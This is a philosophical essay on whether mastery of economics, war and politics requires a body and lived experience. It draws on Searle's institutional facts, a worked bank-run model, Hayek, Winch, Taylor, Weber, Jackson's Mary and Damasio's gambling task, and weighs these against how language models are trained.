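# Whether mastering economics, war and politics requires a human body and human experience

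## The argument and its terms

Economics, war and politics deal partly with what philosophers call institutional facts, which hold only because people collectively accept them. Examples are that a piece of paper is money, that a truce is in force and that a government holds office. A socially defined domain is a field of activity whose objects and standards of success depend partly on what people believe, accept and do. One line of criticism of artificial intelligence concludes that a machine cannot master such a domain, because it has no body, upbringing or place in a society. This argument has no single author and draws on the philosophy of social science, phenomenology (the philosophical study of experience as people live through it), the sociology of knowledge, Austrian economics and military theory. Its opponents think that information is enough for mastery, since whatever a human life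 teaches about markets or elections also leaves traces in text, prices and records.

### Wording an announcement

On June 17, 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026), the central bank of the United States, voted 12–0 to keep its target for the main interest rate between 3.5 and 3.75 percent. Kevin Warsh, the new chair, had cut the announcement to 132 words, from 341 in April, according to ABC News' *A quieter Federal Reserve could mean volatile markets, higher rates* (2026). It gave no hint of what the bank would do next. Warsh called it "a bit shorter, a bit simpler" in the Federal Reserve's *Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference* (2026). The economic part ended with a promise: "The Committee will deliver price stability."

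Firms set prices and workers bargain over wages partly based on the inflation they expect, so a promise like this is easier to keep if people believe it. Whoever drafts it has to judge how traders, employers and politicians will interpret both the promise and the missing hints. ABC News reported that the yield on ten-year government bonds rose from 4.43 to 4.49 percent that day and the S&P 500 share index fell 1.2 percent. Warsh also took questions and the bank published new projections, so nobody can attribute these moves to the wording alone. Still, investors have long watched the wording. In *Central Bank Talk and Monetary Policy*, Bernanke (2004) recalled the headline "It's Not What They Do, It's What They Say" from before a meeting at which everyone expected a rate rise.

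In *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, Warsh (2026) told reporters in October that officials assess the economy by "looking out the window". He then listed what they observe, all of which a computer can read: growth in the first half of the year (which statisticians had revised from 1.8 to 2.4 percent), business investment, payrolls and claims for unemployment insurance. His description makes it less obvious what a system would lack when choosing the words if it had read every statement, speech and price on record but had no lived experience.

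Informational signals are text, prices, images, statistics and other data that a system receives without taking part in the life they record. A central banker also has lived experience, social embedding and standing. Lived experience means having gone through a situation oneself rather than having heard about it, as she did when she paid household bills while prices rose. Social embedding means taking part in a community's talk and relationships, with or without a typical body, as she has done for years among the colleagues and investors who read her statements. Standing means being recognized by others as entitled to act in a role, for example to sign, command or govern, and without it her statements about inflation would be just another opinion.

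### The argument in five steps

1. Human perception, practice and meaning constitute economics, war and politics.
2. To master something that people constitute in this way, one must understand it as its participants do.
3. That understanding comes only from having a body, living a human life or belonging to a society.
4. A system that works from informational signals has none of these.
5. Therefore such a system cannot master economics, war or politics.

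The conclusion follows if the premises are true and the words keep one meaning throughout. The second condition is easy to miss because "understand" and "master" can each mean something more or less demanding in the conclusion than in the premises.

Economists of the Austrian school, who explain economic life by the purposes of individuals, hold a strong form of premise 1. *Why AI and Big Data Cannot Plan an Economy*, published in Mises Wire, contrasts people with a copper atom, which reacts to heat according to fixed constants. It argues that no constant dictates that a 10 percent rise in income will produce an 8 percent rise in consumption, because people act on intentions and intentions change. Economic data are therefore a record of what happened once. If this is right, it limits human forecasters too, so an argument against machines in particular still needs premises 2 to 4.

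Premise 3 combines three claims, all of which appear in the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's view. Fjelland (2020) reports in *Why General Artificial Intelligence Will Not Be Realized* that Dreyfus thought computers could not acquire intelligence at all because they have no body, childhood or cultural practice. In this debate, embodiment means having a body that senses, acts, tires and can come to harm. Dreyfus relied on the idea of tacit knowledge, which people use but have not put, or cannot put, into words, so a programmer cannot write it into a program.

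Later writers tend to stress one claim over the others. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) stresses experience. It argues that language models learn from text how people talk about quenching thirst or the relief of sitting down, but have never felt either. It concludes only that models are "at a disadvantage" with the deeper meanings of words, not that they cannot master anything. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) stresses society and draws a much stronger conclusion. It discusses Ludwig Wittgenstein's talking lion, which people would fail to understand however good its grammar, because understanding depends on taking part in shared practices. On this account, a language model takes part in none and differs in kind from a human speaker.

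Because of the "or" in premise 3, premise 4 has to be that a system has no body, no life and no society. A system with even one of these might still fail to understand, but the argument would not show that it must.

Landgrebe and Smith reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They hold that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and that nobody can model such systems mathematically in a way that lets them run inside a computer. Their argument does not depend on whether money is an institutional fact, so a reply to the five steps does not answer it.

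### Predicting, choosing and acting

Mastery means high competence. In economics, war and politics, it covers the abilities to predict, choose and act well, and a person can have one without the others. For example, one person may predict well how bond markets will respond to a shorter policy statement, another may choose well among five possible drafts, and a third may be able to issue the statement so that markets treat it as policy.

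Machines have their clearest results in prediction. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) paired 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. They had 555 Americans rate the scenarios for appropriateness from 0 to 9, with about 40 ratings per scenario, and asked the language model GPT-4.5 to estimate the average for each. The model's estimates were closer to the averages than any participant's ratings were. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because it had to guess the group's view while people gave their own. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a rating of appropriateness is itself an estimate of a shared standard, but they distinguish the result from "genuine, human-like social understanding". Good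 prediction of social judgements is compatible with premise 3, but it weakens the case for premise 2 if prediction counts as mastery.

Acting in these fields involves other people's consent. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) links this to grounding, the connection between symbols and the things outside language that they stand for. He argues that an agent whose symbols lack this connection to the shared world cannot be a witness or a contracting party. He may be right, but a company has no senses either, and it signs contracts through its officers. Influence requires less than the standing to testify or make contracts. According to *The Post-Turing Condition* (2026), the output of language models already shapes attention, interpretation and coordination, and therefore the construction of social reality, even though the models take no part in forming meaning.

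A thought experiment in economics shows how easily choosing an action can be confused with carrying it out. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, imagine a bodiless agent on the internet that aims to earn a certain sum in a fixed time. It finds work it can sell, compares returns and drops work that pays badly. A cooperative human transfers the money, completes online verification and gets past the checks that keep bots out. Ma and Narayanan conclude that the task needs no embodiment, and the example is persuasive about the planning. But most of the steps left to the human are ones that a bank or website requires a person to do, so the agent relies on the human's status as a person to complete them.

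### Four ways to read "prerequisite"

People who say that mastery requires a body or a human life may mean different things, and evidence against one meaning may not count against another.

People who say that mastery requires a human body may mean that it does so in principle or only in practice. Ma and Narayanan grant that digital environments may carry too little information to simulate reality, but call this "a practical constraint, not a theoretical one". They still expect artificial intelligence to arise first in embodied systems. An engineer could agree with Dreyfus about the next decade and with Ma and Narayanan about what is possible. Writers on both sides acknowledge that claims in principle are harder to establish because humans are the only available example of general intelligence. Bakshi, who thinks that present systems lack much, wants a test that separates what any general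 intelligence needs from what humans happen to have. Ma and Narayanan warn against inferring that a body is necessary just because every intelligent agent so far has been an organism.

The claim is also ambiguous about when a body is needed. A body might be necessary for learning a skill but not for using it later. A central banker who learned in her twenties what inflation does to a family can still use that knowledge when drafting a statement forty years later. If experience matters only for learning, the next question is whether the learner and the user have to be the same individual. In robotics they don't. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a control model, π0, that learned from data gathered on a variety of robot bodies and can fold laundry. Folding laundry is very different from judging the mood of a parliament, and the case shows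 only that some bodily experience can be transferred from one body to another as data.

The requirement may also apply to each individual or to the community that created the practice. No living central banker set interest rates in 1930, but all of them know something about the Great Depression because others lived through it and wrote about it. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) traces human achievement to such communities of knowledge, which written language made possible, but still counts the lack of a body among the present limits of chatbots. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes perceptual grounding through the senses, causal grounding through reliable channels of information, and social grounding through giving reasons in a community. It argues that humans have already done all this grounding and that language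 models rely on the result, which it describes with a borrowed term, "epistemic parasitism". The same paper notes that a person who looks up the capital of France also relies on authors with a connection to Paris. Its objection must then be that models have only borrowed grounding, since everyone borrows some.

Finally, the standard for mastery may be matching human beings or surpassing them. GPT-4.5 beat every participant in the norms experiment but still made errors that few of them would make. It rated reading in church at 2.73, where the human average was 6.43, and waving to a friend in one's own room at 3.02, where the average was 7.72. A system can therefore outdo people on average without judging as they do. Judging as people do may not matter if mastery means winning a war or holding inflation at 2 percent, but it does matter if mastery means judging as a good statesman would.

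### Where the replies strike

Most critics of the argument limit the scope of premise 1 rather than reject it outright. A banknote is money because people accept it as money, but whether a harvest fails or a bridge can bear the weight of a tank does not depend on acceptance. Economics, war and politics all involve many facts of this second kind.

A bolder reply disputes premise 2, holding that a system can be good at something without understanding it from the inside. Wallis (2026), in *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language*, contends that language models "do" language without understanding it, by capturing what sociologists call practices, the shared routines through which people get things done. That claim also casts doubt on premise 4, since a system that has captured a society's practices has acquired something from that society, even if it has not acquired a place in it.

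Ma and Narayanan argue against premise 3. They define intelligence by four properties: motivation, prediction, a grasp of causes and learning from experience. They argue that prediction does not need grounding, and that the other three need an environment where actions have consistent consequences, which can be digital. Their argument depends heavily on two definitions. They define embodiment as mere presence in physical space, which is less than having a body that tires and can be harmed, and they exclude emotion and consciousness from intelligence as human properties it does not require. A critic who thinks fear and resentment drive politics will not accept that exclusion for politics.

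Van Duijn and colleagues collect further replies to premise 3. Concepts such as justice may get their meaning mostly from their relations to other concepts, and text preserves those relations. Speakers can refer to a distant galaxy they have never perceived because they belong to a community that uses its name, and models trained on that community's writing may be able to refer to it too. Some researchers would rather examine the models' internal structure than argue from thought experiments. The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes interactional expertise, which is fluency in a specialist group's language gained by talking with its members, from contributory expertise, which is the ability to do the group's work. If fluency is enough for sound judgement, conversation can provide much of what the body was supposed to provide.

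One can also agree that machines cannot do certain things in politics or war but deny that this is because they lack understanding. Perhaps they lack only standing, which people could grant or withhold regardless of what the machines understand.

### How language models learn, and what reaches them now

Premise 4 is a claim about actual systems, and they have changed. A language model is an AI system that developers train to predict text and usually train further to follow instructions and act as an agent. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the process in stages. In pretraining, the model works through a huge body of text, often trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each point assigns probabilities to what comes next. Training adjusts its parameters to increase the quantity

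L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of earlier tokens the model takes into account and Θ stands for the parameters. Given "The Committee decided to maintain the target", a well-trained model puts a high probability on "range". No one labels the data, since the text itself supplies the right answer. To predict well across so many texts, the model has to pick up grammar, facts and a good deal about how people behave.

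Developers then train the model on examples of the tasks they want it to do. Next, people compare its answers, and developers train a second model to imitate their preferences and adjust the first model to produce answers the second scores highly. For mathematics and code, a program can check whether an answer is correct and reward the model if it is. So even a text-only system has received some human approval and disapproval, a limited form of social contact that goes beyond reading.

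"Only text" no longer describes the systems of 2026. Many models take in images, and some that control robots predict movement commands as tokens. Agents also act, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the code that calls the model repeatedly, runs its tools and returns the results. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that when an agent deletes a file and then cannot open it, it gets feedback from the world on its use of the word "delete". A trading agent whose own order moves the price it reads next also does more than receive signals.

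How far this weakens premise 4 is debatable. Most of the feedback reaches the model as more text in its input, and it changes the model's parameters only if developers train the model further on records of the agent's actions. The outcome has no physical consequences for the agent. Van Duijn and colleagues know of no test of whether acting in the world changes how a model represents what words mean.

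## How money, war and government depend on what people accept

The American philosopher John Searle gave the most detailed defence of premise 1, that human perception, practice and meaning constitute economics, war and politics. *The Construction of Social Reality* (Searle, 1995) describes a customer who orders a beer in a Paris café, drinks it, leaves money on the table and goes. Every object in the scene is physical, but physics and chemistry have no terms for most of what happens. The waiter hands over a beer that belongs to the café, whose owner needs a licence from the French government. The customer owes the listed price even if he never looks at the list.

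Searle contrasts institutional facts like these with brute facts, such as the snow near the summit of Everest, which depend on no human institution. He also says that institutional facts are not matters of taste. A pain exists only because someone feels it, but it can still be true that a man's back hurts. Similarly, anyone who denies that a five-dollar bill is money is mistaken. So a fact can depend on human attitudes and still be open to ordinary investigation.

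### Rules and declarations

Searle calls rules constitutive if they make an activity possible, as the rules of chess do. Other rules regulate an activity that could exist without them, as a law about which side of the road to use regulates driving. Constitutive rules have the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a note counts as money (Y) in the United States (C) if the Bureau of Engraving and Printing issued it (X). One such rule can build on another. Certain sounds count as an English sentence, saying certain sentences counts as making a promise, some promises count as contracts, and one kind of contract counts as a marriage.

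These rules work only while people collectively accept them. Unlike a knife, which cuts because of its physical structure, a twenty-dollar bill buys things because people accept its status. Searle calls this a "status function". People can accept a status without liking it. For example, they go on recognizing property rights when property is very unevenly divided and they themselves have little. Statuses also bring rights and duties, which give people reasons to act that do not depend on what they want at the time.

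Searle later gave language a larger part in the theory, in his book *Making the Social World* (2010). *Human Social Reality and Language*, his summary of the revised version, starts from the different ways in which utterances relate to the world. A statement is supposed to match how things are. An order or a promise is supposed to get someone to change how things are. A declaration makes something the case by representing it as being the case, as when a chairman adjourns a meeting by announcing that it is adjourned or a government announces "War is declared". Searle argues that declarations, or representations that work in the same way, create and maintain all institutional facts except those of language itself.

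The revision covers cases where no physical object serves as X. Smith had raised this problem about money in bank accounts in *The Ontology of Social Reality*. Searle now agrees that most money has no physical existence of its own. The bank keeps a record on a computer disk, and a payment changes the record.

Governments depend on acceptance in the same way. Searle notes that a dictator looks all-powerful from outside but struggles constantly against subversion, because offices and courts function only as far as people accept them. War is a less clear case, and in 1995 Searle left open whether it has constitutive rules. Khalidi's *Three Kinds of Social Kinds* (2015) groups war with money, as something that exists partly because people have attitudes towards that kind of thing.

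The claim about declarations is probably too strong. In a review of *Making the Social World*, Tsohatzidis points out that a judge can sentence someone by saying so, but nobody can spend money, go on strike or obey an order to attack just by saying so. He also finds the theory inconsistent, because it requires the community's acceptance, which would be unnecessary if a declaration created a fact by itself. These objections undermine the idea that declarations alone create social facts, but premise 1 requires only that those facts depend on acceptance, which the objections don't dispute.

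The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in "The Facts of the Social Sciences" (1943), reprinted in his *Individualism and Economic Order*, that no single physical property unites all tools, all medicines or all weapons. An object is a tool because a person has a purpose and thinks the object suitable for it. Similarly, to understand why a man takes a medicine, one has to know that he believes it will help. Knowing that the medicine is useless does not help an observer understand his motive. If Hayek is right, anyone explaining a market or a war has to classify things as the people involved do, which is a step towards premise 2.

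### A bank run

Beliefs can also decide events without changing any rule, as in a bank run. Banks are vulnerable to runs because they let depositors withdraw at any time but make loans that they cannot sell quickly at a high price (Diamond, *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, 2007). *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) presents the standard model of these runs. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the model works.

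A hundred depositors each put 1 unit into a bank, which invests all 100. Each invested unit pays 1.5 at maturity but only 0.8 if the bank sells it early. A depositor can take out 1 unit early, or wait and share the proceeds at maturity with the others who waited.

If the other 99 depositors all wait, a depositor gets 1.5 by waiting and 1 by withdrawing, so waiting is better. If the other 99 all withdraw, the bank can raise only 100 × 0.8 = 80 by selling everything, so it pays 80 people and closes. A depositor who waits then gets nothing, while one who joins the queue at a random place has an 80 percent chance of getting 1 unit back, so withdrawing is better.

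The cases in between show where the choice flips. If k other depositors withdraw, the bank has to sell k/0.8 = 1.25k units to pay them. As long as k is no more than 80, each depositor who waits then receives

1.5 × (100 − 1.25k) / (100 − k)

With 57 withdrawals this comes to just over 1, and with 58 it falls to about 0.98. A depositor should therefore wait if she expects 57 or fewer of the others to withdraw, and run if she expects 58 or more.

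The bank's investments are the same in every case. They yield 150 units in total if everyone waits and 80 if everyone runs. Economists call both outcomes equilibria because no depositor can do better in either one by changing course alone. An auditor who knew everything about the loans could not tell which outcome to expect without knowing something about the depositors. *Bank Runs*, a later paper that extends the model, attributes the runs to pessimistic expectations.

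The loans matter because they determine whether beliefs can have this effect. If the bank could sell its investments early for 1 unit each, it could pay everyone who withdrew and still pay 1.5 to anyone who waited, so nobody would have a reason to run.

A government can also remove the reason to run by guaranteeing every deposit. A depositor who waits then gets at least 1 unit whatever the others do, and if people believe the guarantee, the government may never have to pay. Such insurance has made runs by ordinary depositors rare, but it did not cover everyone who lent to financial firms. Chicago Booth's *Bank runs aren't madness* quotes Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, as saying in 2009 that the events of September and October 2008 had some features of a classic panic. He defined a panic as a general run by providers of short-term funding.

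Searle would distinguish a bank run from the institution it destroys. In *Status functions and institutional facts* (2015), he rejects attempts to explain institutions as equilibria. He drives on the right because everyone else does, but he thinks he ought to keep a promise even if most people break theirs. A deposit is a promise, while a run is closer to driving on the right, since each person acts on a guess about what the others will do. To forecast a run, someone has to estimate k. Withdrawals, prices and messages are all evidence for that estimate, and it is not obvious that the forecaster must also have feared for her own savings.

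### What opinion does not settle

Critics of premise 1 point out that war also involves facts that do not depend on acceptance. A tank stops when it runs out of fuel, whatever the crew believe. Hayek's account helps explain why besieged soldiers may refuse to regard their horses as food, but how long they can hold out depends on how many calories they get. Hayek excluded population statistics and the spread of disease from his argument, calling such subjects natural sciences of society. Even money can have a physical component that does not depend on acceptance. Tieffenbach notes that cowry shells, which some societies have used as money, would survive the extinction of humanity.

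Premise 1 therefore holds only if it means that acceptance partly constitutes these fields. Even within the part that people constitute, some facts do not depend on anyone accepting them. The philosopher Amie Thomasson points out in *Social Entities* that money cannot exist unless people accept something as money, but a recession can exist in a society that has no concept of one. A recession arises from many purchases, loans and dismissals, each of which involves institutional facts, but nobody has to declare or intend the recession itself, and it can happen while everyone thinks the economy is doing well.

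One could object that before people had the concept of a recession, there were only individual downturns and no general category. That may matter to metaphysics, but it matters less to mastery of economics, because people lose their jobs in the individual downturns.

Thomasson describes other ways people can be ignorant of their own institutions. If a society accepts that whoever pulls the sword from the stone is king, and a passing stranger pulls it out when no one is watching, the society has a king without knowing it. People may also accept a king because they think God appointed him, without realizing that he is king only because they accept him.

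They do have some protection from error. Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, states the condition for belonging to an institutional kind K, such as money, in a form that shows why:

x is K if and only if there is a set of conditions C such that people collectively accept that anything meeting C is K, and x meets C.

If Americans collectively accept a certain kind of printed bill as money, they cannot later discover that it was never money, because their acceptance made it money. They could discover that a metal they had accepted as gold was never gold, since the nature of gold does not depend on what anyone accepts. The group cannot be wrong about which conditions it accepts as sufficient for something to be money, but it can be wrong about other aspects of money, such as what causes inflation. An individual member can be badly misinformed even about those conditions.

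Even accepted rules may not settle every case. *Are Social Kinds Vague and Does It Matter?* (2026) argues that vagueness is widespread in social reality, and attributes its neglect to the assumption that collective attitudes determine what belongs to a social kind. If the rules do not settle whether a month of border skirmishes counts as a war, the participants have no inside knowledge of the answer, because there isn't one yet.

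### The premise that is missing

People who take no part in an institution can also know it. On Thomasson's account, outsiders have to discover another society's institutions much as everyone has to discover facts about nature, and they can get them wrong. Historians and archaeologists do this for societies in which they never lived. The additional thing participants have seems to be authority more than insight. A parliament cannot be mistaken about which conditions it has just made sufficient for citizenship, because it made them so, but a foreign lawyer can learn the same conditions by reading the act.

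Premise 2 follows from premise 1 only if finding out what people believe and intend requires a mind or a life like theirs. Hayek comes close to making this claim. On his account, an observer who has never seen an avalanche before can understand why a man runs from one, because the observer knows what he would do himself. If he sees strangers hand over cowrie shells, he can tell that the shells are money only if he already knows what money is. Hayek concluded that people understand others less the more those others differ from them, and that it is meaningless to speak of a mind different from one's own. On this view, a machine with no purposes could record where the shells went but could not recognize a payment.

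Hayek's examples support a weaker conclusion. The observer of the cowrie shells does not belong to the society that uses them, so membership cannot be necessary, but he does need the concept of money. Hayek also held that abstract concepts like exchange remain useful in very foreign places, even where familiar ways of expressing emotion are little help. He assumed that an observer knows such concepts from his own mind. That is plausible for human observers, but it does not rule out other ways of acquiring them. A language model might acquire them from the enormous number of texts in which people pay, owe, lend and steal. The two sides disagree about whether it would acquire the same concepts that way, and premise 1 cannot settle that question.

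One remark in Hayek's essay supports the other side. He wrote that social phenomena are accessible only because "we can understand what other people tell us". People have written down a great deal of what they tell one another.

### Institutions made of words

Searle's theory implies that systems trained on text have an advantage here that they lack with most other subjects. He calls language the fundamental institution, because a tribe could have a language without money or government but could hardly have money or government without a language. A statute, a contract or a written order consists largely of its words. Ceresa and Ceresa (2026), in *The Democratic Ontology Deficit*, a paper critical of language models, concede that "A law is a text." According to Searle, the statement on an American banknote that it is legal tender helps to make it legal tender. A model that reads such texts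 has direct access to part of the institution, whereas a model that reads about thirst has only descriptions.

Changes in acceptance often show up in language too. Searle mentions that Russian revolutionaries wanted everyone to use "comrade" instead of the old forms of address, because the old words helped maintain the old ranks. A system that had read letters and newspapers from before and after 1917 could detect this change.

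But some acceptance is hardly recorded in writing. In another of Searle's examples, a group makes Sally its boss by putting off decisions until she arrives. He also thinks that institutions tend to work best when people hardly notice them, which suggests that people may write least about the most secure arrangements. *Restructuring Searle's Making the Social World* (2013) criticizes him for overestimating the role of language in institutions, and Tsohatzidis's cases of spending, striking and obeying also suggest that he does. A constitution can stay in print long after the army has stopped obeying it. A system given only the constitution could not detect this, though one that also received news reports and records of troop movements might.

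Ceresa and Ceresa, who also measured how language models represent civic roles, make a different objection. They argue that training strips out what makes a judge's words a ruling. "I sentence you to ten years" has force because of who says it, with what authority and to whom, but a model learns to predict the next token in a ruling exactly as it does in a forum post about sentencing.

They are right about where the force comes from, but their conclusion about training goes too far. A ruling normally names the court, the judge, the parties and the date. Later documents also refer to it differently from a forum post. Lawyers cite it, appeal courts review it and prisons record the prisoner's arrival. To predict all these texts well, a model has to distinguish people who can pass sentence from people who only talk about it. A particular model may do this badly, but we would have to test it to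 find out, because using the same training method for both texts doesn't imply that it will.

The objection is much stronger when it concerns what the model itself produces. A model can draft a criminal sentence, a declaration of war or a deposit guarantee without error, but the draft has no force until someone with the standing to issue it does so. Training on more text would not give the model that standing. On Searle's account, standing is itself a status function, so a model would acquire it only if people accepted the model in that role.

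## Whether one must have lived a thing to understand it

Premise 2 requires anyone who masters economics, war or politics to understand them as the participants do. The British philosopher Peter Winch defended a version of this in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958). He argued that an apple falls whether or not anyone has the concept of gravity, but soldiers and ministers act as they do partly because they have the concept of war. An observer who lacked that concept would misdescribe their behaviour. Observers also need the participants' rules to tell which acts are alike. For example, a raised hand in parliament and a cross on a ballot paper can both be votes.

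Winch allowed economists to use terms that the people they study do not use, as long as those terms connect with concepts those people do use. Few people in business speak of "liquidity preference", the wish to hold cash rather than assets that are harder to sell, but the term connects with concepts they use, such as money, profit, cost and risk. An economist who follows this advice needs to understand those concepts but does not need to have run a firm.

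Another passage in the book reads like an objection to language models. Winch argued that understanding Chinese differs from knowing how probable each Chinese word is, since someone could know the probabilities without realizing that the words belonged to a language. Language models learn probabilities too, but theirs depend on context. To predict the answer to a question about last year's wheat price, a model has to take account of the question's content. Winch could reply that the model still does not grasp the point of asking. He may be right, but a grain trader who wants the correct price does not need the model to have that kind of understanding.

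The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argued in *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971) that explaining human action involves interpretation, which means making sense of a text, or something like a text, that is unclear. According to *Revisiting Charles Taylor's 1971 "Interpretation and the Sciences of Man"* (2023), meaning in Taylor's sense is the meaning of something, for someone, and exists only in relation to the meanings of other things. Taylor contrasted societies where independent parties bargain with villages that decide by consensus. A researcher who counted offers and concessions in such a village would be mistaken, because those practices do not exist there.

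In the same essay, Taylor called man "a self-interpreting animal", because how people interpret their situation is part of what it means to them. If a minister comes to see a trade deal as a humiliation, her resentment becomes a fact the other side has to take into account.

Taylor came closest to requiring lived experience when he discussed shame. To explain shame, one has to describe shameful situations, but these are situations that make people feel ashamed and want to hide. This explanation is circular, and Taylor thought that people who do not already grasp part of it cannot come to understand it by collecting more data and may have to change themselves. However, the circle consists of connections between feelings, situations and actions, and novels, letters and court records describe many of these connections. A system trained on these texts would learn a lot about when people feel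 shame and what they do next, so Taylor would have to say what else it needs.

### Caesar and his readers

The German sociologist Max Weber rejected the strongest form of the view that one must have lived a thing to understand it. In *The Methodological Foundations of Sociology*, he wrote that "one need not have been Caesar in order to understand Caesar." He thought that being able to put oneself in the other person's place helps greatly but is not necessary. He made a partial exception for mystical experiences, because he thought people who are not susceptible to them cannot fully understand them.

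Weber also held that every interpretation is a hypothesis. According to an abridged version of his text, *Methodological Foundations of Sociology*, a man may aim a gun because he has orders to in battle or because he is afraid, and observers need further facts to tell which. For a stock exchange panic, Weber recommended working out what investors would have done if they had stayed calm and attributing the difference from what they actually did to emotion. An analyst can do this without sharing the fear, provided that records show how far frightened investors depart from what calm ones would do.

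Weber's remark about Caesar shows that one can understand a person without having lived the same life, but it does not show that a language model, which has not lived any life, could do so. Weber's readers had felt ambition, anger and fear, and they could understand Caesar by imagining stronger forms of those feelings.

### What Mary learns

The philosopher Frank Jackson described a case in "Epiphenomenal Qualia" (1982) that isolates what experience might add to study. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. From black-and-white books and television, she has learned every physical fact about colour and about what happens in people who see it. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. It seems obvious that she learns what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical, but he later gave up that view.

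The American philosopher David Lewis replied in "What Experience Teaches" (1988) that Mary gains abilities rather than knowledge of a new fact. She can now recognize red by looking, remember it, imagine it, and predict some of her own behaviour by imagining how she would react. Critics object that a person with no visual imagination still knows what red is like while looking at a tomato, so this knowledge cannot consist only of those abilities.

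Both sides can agree that whatever Mary lacked before she left the room did not stop her from predicting other people, and this matters more for premise 2 than their disagreement does. Jackson stipulated that she already knew everything physical about people who see red, including what makes them use the word "red". She could therefore have predicted that drivers would stop at a red light and what they would say about its colour.

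No real forecaster has Mary's complete knowledge, so the abilities Lewis describes could be useful. Someone who has been afraid can imagine a situation that no record describes and notice what she feels inclined to do. This method takes little effort and needs no data, but it works only to the extent that other people resemble her.

The philosopher L. A. Paul applied a similar idea to decisions in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people what they could not have learned in any other way, and some also change what they care about. Having a child may do both. Paul argued that people cannot choose whether to become parents by imagining what it would be like for them, because they don't yet know what it is like and may come to want different things. They could consult statistics about how satisfied other parents are, but she thought that deciding on that basis alone would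 mean giving up something important about choosing their own life.

This worry applies less to a finance minister or a general, who mostly chooses for others. Evidence about how other people fared is a normal and respectable basis for such decisions. Lived experience could still matter when officials weigh outcomes. An official who has never been unemployed may know exactly how many jobs a policy will eliminate and still give the losses too little weight. But the official can rely on what unemployed people say about how bad it is.

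### Fear in a bank run and humiliation in a negotiation

Anyone forecasting a bank run has to estimate how many depositors will withdraw their money. A forecaster who has feared for her own savings may remember that she took the bank's silence as bad news and could not bring herself to do the sums. Those memories would help her if she had no other evidence, but depositors have often described such reactions, and banks record who withdrew and when. With this evidence available, knowing how fear feels improves the forecast only if it reveals something about behaviour that the evidence leaves out.

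Psychologists have found that people who know a feeling can still misjudge its effects. In "The Illusion of Courage in Social Predictions" (2005), Leaf Van Boven, George Loewenstein and David Dunning asked people to predict whether others would give an embarrassing performance in public for money. People who did not face the performance themselves overestimated how many would agree. Presumably all of them had been embarrassed before, but remembering embarrassment was not enough for them to judge how strongly it affects a decision.

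Living through a hardship can even make people less sympathetic to others facing it. In "Having 'Been There' Doesn't Mean I Care" (2015), Rachel Ruttan, Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Loran Nordgren found that people who had overcome a hardship such as bullying or unemployment could be harsher than people who had never faced it when judging someone who was failing to cope with it. A former depositor who stayed calm during one bank run might likewise underestimate the next one.

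These experiments show that experience is an unreliable guide, and that forecasters need to check it against what people actually do. They do not show that someone who had never felt embarrassment or hardship would predict better, and such a person might do much worse.

Reactions to humiliation are harder to predict, because people who feel humiliated may refuse offers that serve their interests. Suppose a creditor offers a government a generous loan but insists that the prime minister sign it in the creditor's capital, in front of cameras. A forecaster who looked only at the money would expect her to accept. One who had been publicly humiliated might expect her to refuse, but so might one who had read about the resentment similar ceremonies caused. Experience would probably help most where the least has been written, for instance if the insult depended on an undocumented custom. The forecaster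 would then need to know that custom as well as what humiliation is like.

### Having something at stake

In "Understanding Natural Language" (1979), the American philosopher John Haugeland complained that computers "don't give a damn", which he thought was a different problem from lacking information. One of his examples is a fable in which a snake kills a farmer's son and the farmer cuts off part of the snake's tail. The farmer later brings food and proposes that they forgive each other. The snake refuses, because the farmer will never forget his son and the snake will never forget its tail. According to Haugeland, readers get the point of such stories because things matter to them, including what kind of people they are.

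In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished "reckoning", which computers do well, from "judgement". Reckoning covers calculation and the kind of pattern-finding that machine learning performs. Judgement is deliberation that rests on ethical commitment and suits the actual situation. He argued that a system capable of judgement would have to distinguish the world from its own representations of it and care about getting the world right. He doubted that existing methods would produce such a system, but he did not rule out that a machine could have judgement.

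By his definition, a system without commitments lacks judgement, but it may still choose well. This is most likely when somebody has set it a clear and sensible goal, such as finding the cheapest route for a supply convoy. If the goal is wrong, a lack of concern could do real damage. A central banker who cares about the public may notice that a policy meets its inflation target while ruining people for no good reason, and question the target. A system that only pursued the target would have no reason to. Designers can instruct a system to look for such side effects, but they then need experiments to find out how well it does so. Caring can also lead to worse decisions, since a general who wants revenge may fight a battle that he should avoid.

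### The gambling experiments

The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that feelings help people choose because the brain links possible actions to bodily states that accompanied good or bad outcomes in the past. He called these states somatic markers. If he is right, a system without such feelings might understand its options and still choose badly.

The best-known test is the Iowa Gambling Task. As Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) describe it in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, players receive $2,000 in play money and draw cards from four decks. Every card from decks A and B wins $100, and every card from C and D wins $50, but some cards also carry a loss. The averages for ten cards are:

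- A or B: $1,000 in winnings − $1,250 in losses = −$250
- C or D: $500 in winnings − $250 in losses = +$250

The players do not know this, or that the game ends after 100 cards.

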